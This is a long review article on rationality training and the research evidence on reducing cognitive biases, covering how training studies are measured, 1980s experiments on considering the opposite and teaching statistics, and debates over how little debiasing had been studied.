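# Rationality training and the evidence on reducing cognitive biases

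## What cognitive biases are and how attempts to reduce them are measured

Rationality training is teaching meant to improve how people form beliefs and pursue their goals. Much of it deals with cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement and choice that psychologists have catalogued since the early 1970s. Universities cover these biases in critical-thinking courses, and researchers have built video games to reduce six that matter in military intelligence analysis. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit founded in Berkeley, California, in 2012, has run workshops meant to correct cognitive biases. People who say such teaching works may mean that it raises quiz scores, that it improves lives, or something in between.

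### Bias and the standard it departs from

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of good reasoning. A clerk who misreads figures, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is not biased, because the errors have no consistent direction. In *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) count both misjudgements of fact and failures of logical consistency as biases. Someone who prefers $20 today to $25 in a week, but $25 in 51 weeks to $20 in 50 weeks, has made no factual error, and either preference alone would be defensible. The two are inconsistent because after 50 weeks the distant choice becomes the near one. Similarly, a person who keeps planning to eat well and keeps giving in to snacks shows a bias, but a person who plans to eat badly and does so does not.

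Five biases come up often in research on training. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Giving Debiasing Away* (Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, 2009) gives the example of Glenn Morton, a former creationist, who described his old resistance to the evidence for natural selection as a demon at the gate of his senses that let in only evidence supporting his beliefs.

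Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw it stop at 65.

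Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case from a description. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. One sketch, of a 30-year-old married man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, so the chance that he was an engineer was 70% for the first group and 30% for the second. Both groups estimated 50%. When people were given no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

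Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy warrants. In a study that Soll and colleagues describe, chief financial officers gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's US stock market return. Over nine years, the ranges contained the actual return 33% of the time.

The bias blind spot is the belief that other people are biased and that one is much less biased oneself. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) surveyed students and airport travellers, who on average rated themselves less subject to various biases than their classmates or fellow travellers.

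Some scholars dispute how much these findings count against human reasoning. The quick rules of thumb behind many biases usually serve people well, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote. Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, treat a bias as simply a tendency to reach a certain kind of conclusion, which needs correcting only where it does harm. A course that taught people to distrust every first impression could make them slower without making them more accurate.

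### How slow thinking can correct fast thinking

Many explanations of bias, and many remedies, start from the distinction between intuition and deliberate reasoning that Kahneman (2002) set out in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. Intuition, which psychologists often call System 1, is fast, automatic and effortless. Deliberate reasoning, or System 2, is slow and takes effort, but it can follow a rule. In Kahneman's account, people check their intuitions only lightly and accept many that are wrong.

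His illustration is a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but almost everyone thinks first of 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Although the students tested could certainly do the sum, 47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong because they had not checked their answer.

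Lilienfeld and colleagues interpret most techniques against confirmation bias as attempts to move people from the automatic mode into the controlled one, so that reasoning can override the first impression. Soll and colleagues point out that, besides slowing down, a person needs at least a rough grasp of the right rule and must apply it reasonably well. Someone who has never learned about base rates can think about Dick for an hour and still answer 50%. Kenyon and Beaulac cite experiments in which trying to correct oneself even made the bias worse. People went over the case again, found more support for the conclusion they already favoured, and came away convinced that they had checked it.

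The two modes are a loose description of how people think. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, object that the word "system" suggests two separate mechanisms in the brain and doesn't explain where biases come from. They trace biases to the way networks of neurons process information and to habits of mind that evolved among hunter-gatherers. If this theory is right, training should produce narrow gains more readily than general ones, but only trials can settle how broadly training works.

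### Three classes of remedy

Debiasing is any attempt to remove a cognitive bias or make it weaker or less frequent. Psychologists have studied debiasing far less than the biases themselves, but they have tried a wide range of methods. *Debiasing* (Larrick, 2004) sorts these methods into motivational, cognitive and technological.

Motivational remedies give people a reason to try harder, such as payment for accuracy or having to justify a decision to others. According to Larrick, they have had limited success except where people already know how to do better. When Tversky and Kahneman offered money for accurate answers in their anchoring experiment, for example, the number on the wheel affected estimates as much as before. In an experiment described by Soll and colleagues, people who could earn money for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on a reliable formula with their own ideas,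 and they did worse than people without the incentive.

Cognitive remedies change how a person thinks about a problem. One is to "consider the opposite", which means thinking of reasons why one's judgement might be wrong. Another is teaching people the rules of statistics or economics. Debiasing training is a cognitive remedy because it teaches the person without changing the rewards or how the choice is presented.

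Technological remedies delegate part of a judgement to an external procedure, such as a computer program or a formula that adds up scores on the relevant factors. Soll and colleagues report that even formulas that give every factor the same weight outperform expert judgement.

Another approach, called choice architecture, changes how choices are presented. An employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out can raise membership by as much as 37 percentage points without any training. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) uses "debiasing" only for methods that work in the decision-maker's mind, whereas earlier reviews also used it for choice architecture. None of the 100 experiments in the 2024 review directly compared the two approaches, so even a successful training trial does not show whether a better form or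 default would have worked better.

### How a training study works

In a typical trial, participants first take a test of bias (the pre-test). Researchers then randomly assign them to the training or to a comparison group, which may get nothing, an unrelated video or another form of teaching. This random assignment makes the study a randomised controlled trial. Everyone takes a similar test immediately after the training (the post-test) and, in the better studies, a delayed test weeks or months later.

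Tests differ from bias to bias. To measure the bias blind spot, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (*Bias Blind Spot*, 2015) give participants descriptions of 14 biases. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how much the average American shows each bias and how much they show it themselves. The score is the average gap between the two ratings, so someone who rates the average American 5 and himself 3 on every bias scores 2. Effective training should bring the score towards zero. But a participant could also lower his score by learning to rate himself as biased as everyone else, without judging actual cases any differently.

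Studies of training use a comparison group because scores can change without any training. In one trial that Korteling and colleagues review, participants who had watched a video unrelated to biases were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it, apparently just from practice with the test. Regression toward the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, can also look like improvement from training. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees landed better after a scolding and worse after praise, and concluded that scolding works. But a very bad landing is partly bad luck, so the next one will probably be better whatever the instructor does. People who sign up for a course at a low point in their lives may improve for the same reason. A randomly assigned comparison group is subject to the same practice effects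 and regression, so the difference between the groups is an estimate of what the training added.

To compare results from different tests, researchers turn that difference into an effect size:

*d* = (mean of the trained group − mean of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores spread around their mean. Suppose a test gives up to 20 points for resisting bias, and its scores have a standard deviation of 5. If the trained group averages 12.5 and the comparison group 11, *d* is the 1.5-point difference divided by 5, or 0.3. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of that size moves an average person from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the untrained group. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect close to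 this across randomised trials with students. Many papers report *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for small samples.

Researchers also express a change over time within one group in standard deviations. This *d* includes any effects of practice and regression to the mean, so it is not equivalent to a *d* between randomised groups. Any effect size is also hard to interpret if the test is poor. In several trials, the items in the anchoring questionnaires correlated only weakly with one another, and Korteling and colleagues declined to draw any conclusion about anchoring from these questionnaires.

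### Five outcomes

A training study can report success on any of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What improves | A typical measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The person can name and explain a bias | A quiz on definitions |
| Test performance | The person gives fewer biased answers | A bias test straight after training |
| Retention | The effect is still present weeks or months later | A similar test after a delay |
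| Transfer | The effect appears in problems and settings unlike those of the training | A realistic task that does not look like a bias test |
| Results in life | Work, money, health or relationships go better | A long follow-up of trained and untrained people |

Knowledge of biases is the easiest result to produce, and it often changes little else. Kenyon and Beaulac describe a dilemma for teachers: students readily learn and remember what the biases are, but this does not reliably reduce them, while considering the opposite does reduce them in experiments but is hard to remember and do without an experimenter's prompt. The bias blind spot is part of the reason. In one study by Pronin and colleagues, people who had rated themselves better than average read how a bias could have produced that rating, and still insisted that it was accurate and objective. Expertise does not reliably protect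 people either. Kahneman recalled that he and Tversky began by studying researchers thoroughly trained in statistics, whose intuitions about sample size violated principles they knew well. He and Tversky noticed the same errors in themselves.

A good score straight after training is better evidence, but people tested then have the rule fresh in mind and can guess what the experimenter hopes to see. The improvement may also fade. In one trial, a slideshow lecture reduced several errors of probability judgement, but the effect had shrunk significantly four weeks later. Korteling and colleagues accepted two weeks as the minimum delay for a test of retention, though they thought studies of a year or more were needed for practical purposes.

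Transfer is how widely people apply a lesson, which is separate from how long they retain it. Near transfer means success on new items of a familiar kind. Far transfer means better decisions in a different field, preferably measured when people do not know they are being tested. For example, weather forecasters learn to attach accurate probabilities to the weather through training and prompt feedback, but such experts are as badly calibrated as everyone else on unfamiliar topics, according to Soll and colleagues.

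Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested far transfer with a business case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, that students solved without knowing its purpose. Trained students chose the inferior solution, the one that fitted the initial hypothesis, less often than untrained students. This is much stronger evidence than another questionnaire would have provided. Korteling and colleagues still doubt that it shows a general change, because the students might have learned only to look for evidence against a hypothesis and kept their other habits of favouring what they believed. Most research does not include such a test. Of the 32 experiments on debiasing in the narrow sense that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in a laboratory and five in the field.

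Most people would want the training to improve their lives, but such improvements are the hardest results to attribute to it. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, cite research that correlates less biased decision-making with a lower risk of alcohol and drug use and lower rates of childhood delinquency. Childhood delinquency comes before any course an adult could take, which suggests that upbringing or ability may explain both the behaviour and the test scores. Sound decisions can also turn out badly through bad luck, so a study needs many people or many decisions to detect a modest improvement. Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether gains on the targeted tasks lead to meaningful changes in real decisions. People may also be happier after a workshop because they made friends there or finally changed jobs, even though their biases are as strong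 as before.

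## The experiments of the 1980s on considering the opposite and teaching statistics

Psychologists began testing ways to reduce biases within a few years of cataloguing them, and early assessments were discouraging. In 1981 the American psychologist Hal Arkes reviewed the errors clinicians make in diagnosing patients and called instruction about biases, on its own, "absolutely worthless". He thought more highly of methods that changed what clinicians did, such as having them consider alternative diagnoses.

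Baruch Fischhoff reviewed the wider field a year later. He had been the first to document hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe they could have predicted it. He distinguished biases that come from the task from biases that come from the person, and Soll and colleagues still base their classification of remedies on this distinction. If a bias comes from the task, a clearer question or higher stakes should be enough to correct it. For biases that come from the person, Fischhoff listed remedies of increasing strength, from a warning that the bias exists, through feedback on the person's own errors, to a long course of training. The weaker remedies had mostly failed against hindsight bias and overconfidence. Intensive feedback had reduced overconfidence, but a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had also reduced it with a method that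 took much less effort. People wrote down reasons against their answers to general-knowledge questions, and their confidence then matched their accuracy somewhat better.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) turned this simple method into a general remedy. They proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had already noticed. If so, getting people to think of those possibilities should reduce all of these biases. They tested the idea in two experiments with 150 participants.

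The first experiment built on a well-known one from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, criticized the other, and ended up with more extreme views. In 1984 the researchers repeated the procedure with different instructions. They told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and another to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

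People told to be fair remained about as biased as people given no special instruction. Those told to consider the opposite no longer favoured the study on their own side, and their views did not become more extreme. Most people think they are already being fair, but considering the opposite gives them a specific task. A supporter of the death penalty who is pleased with the sample in a favourable study has to imagine the same sample in an unfavourable one, and may notice that he would then have called it too small.

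The second experiment dealt with first impressions. People who want to find out whether a stranger is an extravert tend to choose questions such as how he would liven up a party, which even a shy person will answer in a way that sounds extraverted. Considering the opposite again corrected the bias more than asking people to be fair did. Across the two experiments, the researchers prompted people to consider the opposite both by telling them to and by giving them materials that made it easier to think of.

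The comparison with the appeal to fairness also answers the objection that participants were only trying to please the experimenter. An instruction to be unbiased makes it very clear what the experimenter wants, so if participants had improved only to please, the group given that instruction should have improved most.

Later work extended the method to anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to estimate the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price. Experts who listed arguments against the price were less influenced by it. The theory is that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so a high price would make people think of the car's good points, and listing reasons against the price would make them think of its faults as well. This is a better test than a laboratory quiz because the participants knew the subject and the car was real.

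In all of these experiments, though, someone prompted the participants at the moment of judgement, so the results do not answer Kenyon and Beaulac's objection that the method is hard to use without a prompt.

### When the list of reasons is too long

Fischhoff had recommended that people counter hindsight bias by arguing against the inevitability of what happened. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that people who follow this advice too diligently end up more biased. Their students read a passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won, others read that the Gurkhas had won, and a control group was given no outcome. Students who were given an outcome then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

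In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, the control group gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of victory. Students who had learned that this side won, and who listed no thoughts, said they would have given it 58% without this knowledge. This ten-point gap is ordinary hindsight bias. The estimate was 54% among students who listed two thoughts and 68% among those asked for ten. The first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Students asked for two thoughts gave the losing side a 45% chance of winning, and those asked for ten gave it 24%.

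Sanna and colleagues explain this by how easily thoughts come to mind. People judge how likely something is partly from the reasons they can think of and partly from how hard it was to think of them. Two reasons come quickly, which suggests that there are more. Ten are hard to find, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone otherwise. In the first experiment, students asked for ten thoughts managed fewer than seven on average. In the second, the median difficulty rating on a seven-point scale was 3 for two thoughts and 6 for ten. Norbert Schwarz, the second author, had found the same pattern in 1991, when people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall six. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, reported that the backfire disappeared when people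 attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

Even at face value, these results are better evidence that listing ten thoughts does harm than that listing two helps, because the 54% did not differ significantly from the 58% for students who listed nothing.

There are also doubts about the data. Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reports that Lawrence Sanna left the university in 2012, after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn presented evidence of odd statistical patterns in his work. The psychologist Uli Schimmack, in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), cites a count of eight retracted papers. The 2002 paper is not one of them. But Schimmack took nine of Sanna's effects, including those in the 2002 paper, from a meta-analysis of research on ease of recall, and all nine were larger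 than one standard deviation. Effects in the rest of that research were much smaller, and he found no credible replications of Sanna's experiments. Schwarz, who helped plan the hindsight experiments but was not present when they were run, replied that he had no reason to think the pattern would fail to replicate. He wrote that many other studies agreed with it and that the theory does not predict the size of the effect.

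Schwarz's defence supports the mechanism more than it supports these particular numbers. Until someone else repeats the experiment, the backfire justifies little more than asking people for two or three counter-arguments instead of ten.

### Teaching the law of large numbers

Considering the opposite requires no new knowledge, but a second line of research, led by Richard Nisbett at the University of Michigan, tried to teach people better rules of inference and to see how widely they would use them. Most psychologists expected little from this. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike had found that practice at one task hardly helped with another. People who learned to estimate the areas of some rectangles, for example, did little better on rectangles of another size and shape. Psychologists took this to refute the old belief that studying Latin or mathematics trains the mind in general.

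In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is likely to be closer to the population it comes from. Most people already have some grasp of this. They would trust a poll of a thousand voters over a poll of ten, but they may still rule out a college after one dull afternoon on campus.

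The first experiment had 347 participants, adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey. One group learned the rule in the abstract by reading four pages on sampling and then watching the experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from a glass urn in which 70% were blue and 30% red. The experimenter noted on a blackboard how far each sample was from the true proportion. A second group instead read three worked examples, all on matters that can be measured objectively, such as sport. A third group had both kinds of training, which took about 25 minutes. A fourth group received only a one-sentence definition and a brief example, to check whether a reminder would be enough. A fifth had no training.

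Everyone then wrote answers to problems from everyday life. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a few minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer points out that the traveller has seen far too few plays to judge. The main coder, who did not know which training each participant had received, noted whether each answer used statistical reasoning and, if so, whether the reasoning was sound.

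| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those answers that used it well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 54% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% |

The definition alone made no detectable difference, which is consistent with Arkes's doubts about simply telling people things. The abstract rule and the examples helped about equally, and together they helped more. The researchers also tested whether training made participants criticize small samples even when the criticism didn't apply. On three of the seven problems where it didn't apply, trained participants made the criticism about 16% of the time and untrained participants about 10%. On the other four, training made no noticeable difference.

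Surprisingly, people who had seen only objective examples improved as much on problems about lotteries and personal impressions as on objective ones. A second experiment, with 166 Michigan undergraduates, varied the subject of the examples. The share of statistical answers rose from 53% without training to between 72% and 81% with it. Students did no better on the kind of problem they had practised than on the others.

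These conditions favoured transfer, as Fong and colleagues acknowledge. The test came straight after the lesson, and they had left out problems so hard that almost no untrained person reasons statistically about them. The test booklet also told trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, a hint people don't get when choosing a college.

### A telephone survey about sport

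Fong and colleagues therefore looked for the effect where students would not expect a test. They telephoned 193 men from an introductory statistics course at Michigan, a random half in the first week of the term and the other half in the last week. The caller said she was surveying opinions on sport, and began with real matters of opinion, such as what colleges should do about recruiting violations. None of the students voiced suspicion.

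One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Many people say that success has made him lazy. The statistical answer is regression toward the mean, since an award-winning season is partly luck. The share of students who gave this kind of answer rose from 16% at the start of the term to 37% at the end. On a similar question, about why the best batting averages of the first two weeks never last a whole season, it rose from 50% to 70%. Two other questions, one about tie-breaks in squash and one about a large study of marriage and athletic performance, showed no effect, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

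This is the strongest of the early results, because the students did not know that anyone was testing their reasoning. But the study compared students at the start and end of the same course, without a comparison group from a different course, so other things they learned that term may have contributed. At the end of the term, most students still did not give a statistical explanation for the rookie's decline. Testing them in the last week of term also could not show whether the lesson would last.

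In an experiment published in 1991, Fong and Nisbett tested whether the effects of statistical training last. They taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one domain, then tested them in that domain or another, either immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, people again did as well in the new domain as in the familiar one. After two weeks, their performance in the familiar domain had not declined, but they did significantly worse in the new one, though still better than people without training. They seemed to have remembered the rule itself rather than the details of the examples. The complete transfer found in 1986 was therefore partly due to testing people soon after training.

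### What two years of graduate school teach

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, studied much longer training. They tested first-year graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan, and tested many of them again two years later. One question described an unpopular police chief whose mayor says that crime has fallen by 12% since the appointment, and asked which piece of evidence would most weaken the mayor's case. The best answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. Another option is that the chief has business contacts with people involved in organised crime, which has no bearing on whether he reduced crime.

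Psychology students improved greatly on questions about statistics and comparison groups, medical students improved substantially, and law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. This matches what the courses teach. Psychology students learn statistics while doing research on human behaviour, and medical students constantly hear about false positives and uncertain diagnoses, whereas chemistry students rarely deal with chance in their first two years. Practice with the test does not explain the gains, since 129 medical students who took it twice within about six weeks scored no higher the second time.

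The researchers repeated part of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, this time comparing first-year with third-year students. Psychology students in social areas, such as personality and clinical psychology, averaged 40.5% on these questions in the first year and 64.2% in the third. Chemistry students averaged 29.0% and 33.8%. Psychology students in areas closer to natural science scored lower in the third year than in the first, but there were only eight or nine of them in each year. They had studied statistics too, so if the difference between the two psychology groups is real, it suggests that students need to practise statistics on everyday behaviour.

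Students chose their own graduate subjects rather than being randomly assigned to them, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the urn experiment. Those who choose psychology may be readier to learn statistical reasoning. At Michigan, only 18 of the 31 chemistry students were still enrolled for the second test. However, the students who took both tests had similar initial scores in statistical reasoning across subjects, so the psychology students did not start out better at it.

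Some rules of logic proved much harder to teach. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is the A and the 7, but few people choose the 7. Lehman and colleagues cite experiments in which a whole course in logic did not improve performance on such problems, while a brief lesson on obligations did. People easily see that an official checking vaccinations must look at the passengers who are entering the country and at the forms that show no vaccination, although the logic is the same as in the card puzzle. Lehman and colleagues conclude that rules are easiest to teach when people have already partly worked them out from experience.

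People can also learn to apply the rule that two things together are never more likely than either one alone. In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who was active in social causes as a student, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They are wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 1989 Franca Agnoli and David Krantz reduced such errors by training people with Venn diagrams, in which one circle lies inside or overlaps another. Truong (2022) replicated the result in a modified form, and the training transferred to new problems even when he concealed its purpose.

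### Cost-benefit rules

Nisbett's group also taught rules for making choices. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, took three from economics: choose the option with the greatest net benefit, count opportunity costs (the value of whatever one gives up by making a choice), and ignore sunk costs (money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered). Arkes and Blumer had described in 1985 how people break the last rule, sitting through a bad film because they have already paid for it and watched the first part. The ticket money is gone whether they stay or leave, so they should consider only how to spend the next hour.

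The research covered people with extensive formal training in these rules and beginners randomly assigned to a brief lesson. Training affected both groups' reasoning and reported behaviour. One question was whether people owned a microwave oven, on the theory that someone who counts the value of time will pay for a machine that saves it.

Because beginners were randomly assigned, the evidence does not rest only on comparing economists with everyone else, who differ from them in many other ways. The result suggests an effect on daily life but does not establish one, because the behaviour was self-reported. Someone who has just learned that it is rational to walk out of a bad film may remember more times he did so, or may be less embarrassed to mention them.

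### Which remedy for which bias

By 1991 Arkes had proposed that some remedies work on one bias and fail on another because biases have different causes. He divided biases into three classes by cause, each with its own remedy.

Strategy-based errors occur when a person uses a quick method because a better one seems too much trouble. For example, someone who wants to know whether a medicine works may count the patients who took it and recovered, but ignore those who recovered without it. Arkes expected incentives to reduce these errors in people who know the better method, because the extra effort is worth making when mistakes have worse consequences.

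Association-based errors are a by-product of how memory works. One idea automatically brings related ideas to mind, which is usually useful but also makes a known outcome seem obvious and a favourite belief seem well supported. On this theory, paying people to be accurate should do little to reduce these errors, because people never chose the faulty process and do not notice it. They need a prompt that brings other ideas to mind, such as considering the opposite. If Mussweiler and colleagues are right about how anchors work, the theory would also explain why Tversky and Kahneman's offer of money for accuracy had no effect on anchoring.

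Psychophysical errors arise because people do not react to quantities in proportion to their size. Losing $100 hurts, but someone who has already lost $10,000 hardly minds losing another $100, so he keeps putting money into a failing project. Arkes's remedy is to change the point from which people measure gains and losses, or to have them consider new gains and losses. For instance, an investor could ask whether he would put $100 into the project if he had just heard of it.

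Arkes's scheme explains the early failures well, since a warning neither raises the penalty for errors nor brings a particular counter-argument to mind. It is less convincing as a guide to new cases, because a single bias can have several causes. If researchers classify a bias by the remedy that worked on it, the scheme doesn't explain why the remedy worked. Teaching rules is also hard to fit into the scheme. Arkes classifies the sunk-cost effect as a psychophysical error, yet Larrick and colleagues reported an improvement after teaching people an economic principle.

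Fong and colleagues also found that people may know a rule but fail to see that it applies, an obstacle the three classes do not clearly cover. They asked students why a businesswoman who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Among students who had never taken statistics, 5% gave a statistical explanation, such as luck on the first visit. In another version, the diner is a businessman in Japan who cannot read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it, and 50% of such students mentioned chance.

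## The claim that debiasing had hardly been studied

The experiments of the 1980s had produced promising results, but twenty years later psychologists still said that debiasing had hardly been studied. In 2009, Lilienfeld and colleagues reported the results of a search they had run on 19 June 2008 in PsycInfo, a large database of psychological publications. They found 1,211 references for "cognitive bias" and "cognitive biases" and 158 for "debias" and "debiasing", or one on debiasing for every 7.7 on cognitive bias. The founders of CFAR later used the same lack of research in their own arguments.

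Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009), in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, made a similar complaint that year. Managers, doctors and lawyers who learned about biases wanted to know how to avoid them, but researchers could mostly only describe them. Milkman and colleagues also expected tests of remedies to help explain the biases. For example, people tend to claim too much credit for a group's work. One team suspected that people were thinking only of their own work, and found that people claimed less credit when they also had to estimate everyone else's share.

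### War, terrorism and biased thinking

Lilienfeld wanted more research on debiasing mainly because of political violence. In *Can psychology save the world?* (2007), an essay for the British Psychological Society, he argued that ideological fanaticism is the greatest threat to the world, that biased thinking is necessary but not sufficient for fanaticism, and that critical thinking is the most effective partial remedy. He proposed an experiment in which psychologists would design a course against confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and naive realism (the belief that one sees the world exactly as it is). They would randomly assign children in several countries to this course or to their usual lessons, and measure the long-term effect on fanaticism. He doubted that anyone would ever run the experiment. Apart from the practical difficulty, he thought the greatest obstacle was how little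 research there was on methods that work.

That last point is hard to reconcile with his claim that critical thinking is the most effective remedy for fanaticism, since nobody can know that if hardly anyone has tested ways of correcting bias. Nearly everyone shows some confirmation bias, but very few people become fanatics, so a course could make the average pupil less biased without affecting the few who would have turned violent.

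The 2009 article is more careful. Lilienfeld and colleagues leave open whether psychologists can debias large numbers of people and whether doing so would reduce conflict. They note that many suicide terrorists are intelligent and highly educated, so ordinary schooling may give little protection. They also respond to the worry that learning to see every side of a dispute will lead people to think all sides are equally right. They argue that understanding why a terrorist believes the West wants to destroy his religion can help someone show that the belief is false.

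They complained that there was little research on confirmation bias, that the various methods had no common theory behind them, and that the results were mixed. A short lesson about biases, for instance, had reduced errors in some studies but not in others. Clinicians who delayed their diagnoses showed less confirmation bias, but nobody knew whether delay would help outside a clinic.

### Why more research might still end in failure

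Lilienfeld and colleagues listed six barriers that could make even well-designed training fail. People who think they are unbiased may see no need for it. Others may accept that they are biased but not believe that it harms them. These two barriers matter more for a compulsory school course than for a workshop that people choose to attend.

Another barrier is that people may not apply what they learn outside the lesson, or may not apply it for long. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel prizes but believed in treating cancer with large doses of vitamin C despite overwhelming evidence against it. Lilienfeld and colleagues explained the problem of duration with a comparison from research on antisocial behaviour in children. Some treatments are meant to work permanently, while others, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, must continue for life. Nobody knew which kind debiasing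 was more like, or whether people would need refresher sessions.

The effects may also depend on personality, age and culture. A dogmatic person may resist a lesson that an open-minded person accepts but needs less. Training may even backfire. Besides Sanna's work on hindsight bias, Lilienfeld and colleagues cite research on attitude "inoculation", in which people who heard a weak version of an argument became more resistant to the argument itself. A teacher who asks students to consider the other side, and then presents it badly, may leave them more certain of their own. Finally, a lesson in reasoning may do little to reduce extremists' hatred of their enemies.

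Most of these barriers are research questions, so they support the call for more research. But they also weaken the idea that a shortage of research was the main obstacle to better thinking. If lessons do not carry over to new problems, more papers on the same kind of lesson would not change that.

### What the keyword search missed

A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms for the same subject. In their own article, Lilienfeld and colleagues cite fourteen published papers on four methods that might reduce confirmation bias or related errors: considering alternatives, taking another person's perspective, delaying a decision and learning about biases. Only three have a form of the word "debias" in their titles. The Michigan researchers of the 1980s wrote about "statistical training" and "graduate training". A database search also covers abstracts, so it may have found some of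 these papers, but it would easily miss work that teachers file under critical thinking or statistics education.

It could also miss research on calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites studies from the 1980s in which expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who get regular feedback like weather forecasters, showed little or no overconfidence. These results are directly relevant to how people might overcome a bias, even though the researchers were not training anyone.

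The figure of 1,211 is no more reliable. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl count more than 150 articles and book chapters on that one bias since 1975, about as many as Lilienfeld and colleagues found on all debiasing. Work on hindsight need not use the phrase "cognitive bias", so the figure may leave some of it out. Clinical psychologists also use the phrase for the tendency of anxious people to notice threats, so some of the 1,211 references probably did not concern errors of judgement in Kahneman's sense. The true ratio could be well above or well below 7.7.

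Even an exact ratio would not show how much psychologists knew, because databases list reviews and comments along with experiments, and one large trial can provide more evidence than twenty small ones. The right ratio is also unclear, since a single remedy that worked against many biases would take fewer papers to study than the biases would.

Nobody appears to have published a later count of the same terms. The nearest substitute comes from Fasolo and colleagues, who searched for experiments on reducing bias in judgements and decisions. The 100 they included were published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two tested debiasing in the narrow sense, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined the two. When describing the debiasing methods, they cite seven articles from before 2012, the earliest being the one by Fong, Krantz and Nisbett.

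This count is also too low. Fasolo and colleagues included only journals with above-average influence, and although they set no limit on dates, their review has nothing from before 1986. It therefore omits the 1980 experiment on listing reasons against one's answers and the 1984 experiments on considering the opposite. Still, 32 experiments in 37 years is less than one a year. Even if the reviewers had missed nine out of every ten, researchers around the world would have published only about nine a year on a problem that supposedly affects everyone. So the claim that debiasing had received little study holds up better than the figures first offered for it.

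### The studies that were missing

By 2008 psychologists had plenty of evidence that an instruction or a short lesson could change people's answers on the same day. They had much less evidence on whether the change lasted, and almost none on whether it improved people's lives.

Lilienfeld's imaginary experiment would have combined random assignment, a delay of many months and a direct measure of what people did. None of the best-known early studies, including those on considering the opposite and on lessons about costs and benefits, had all three features.

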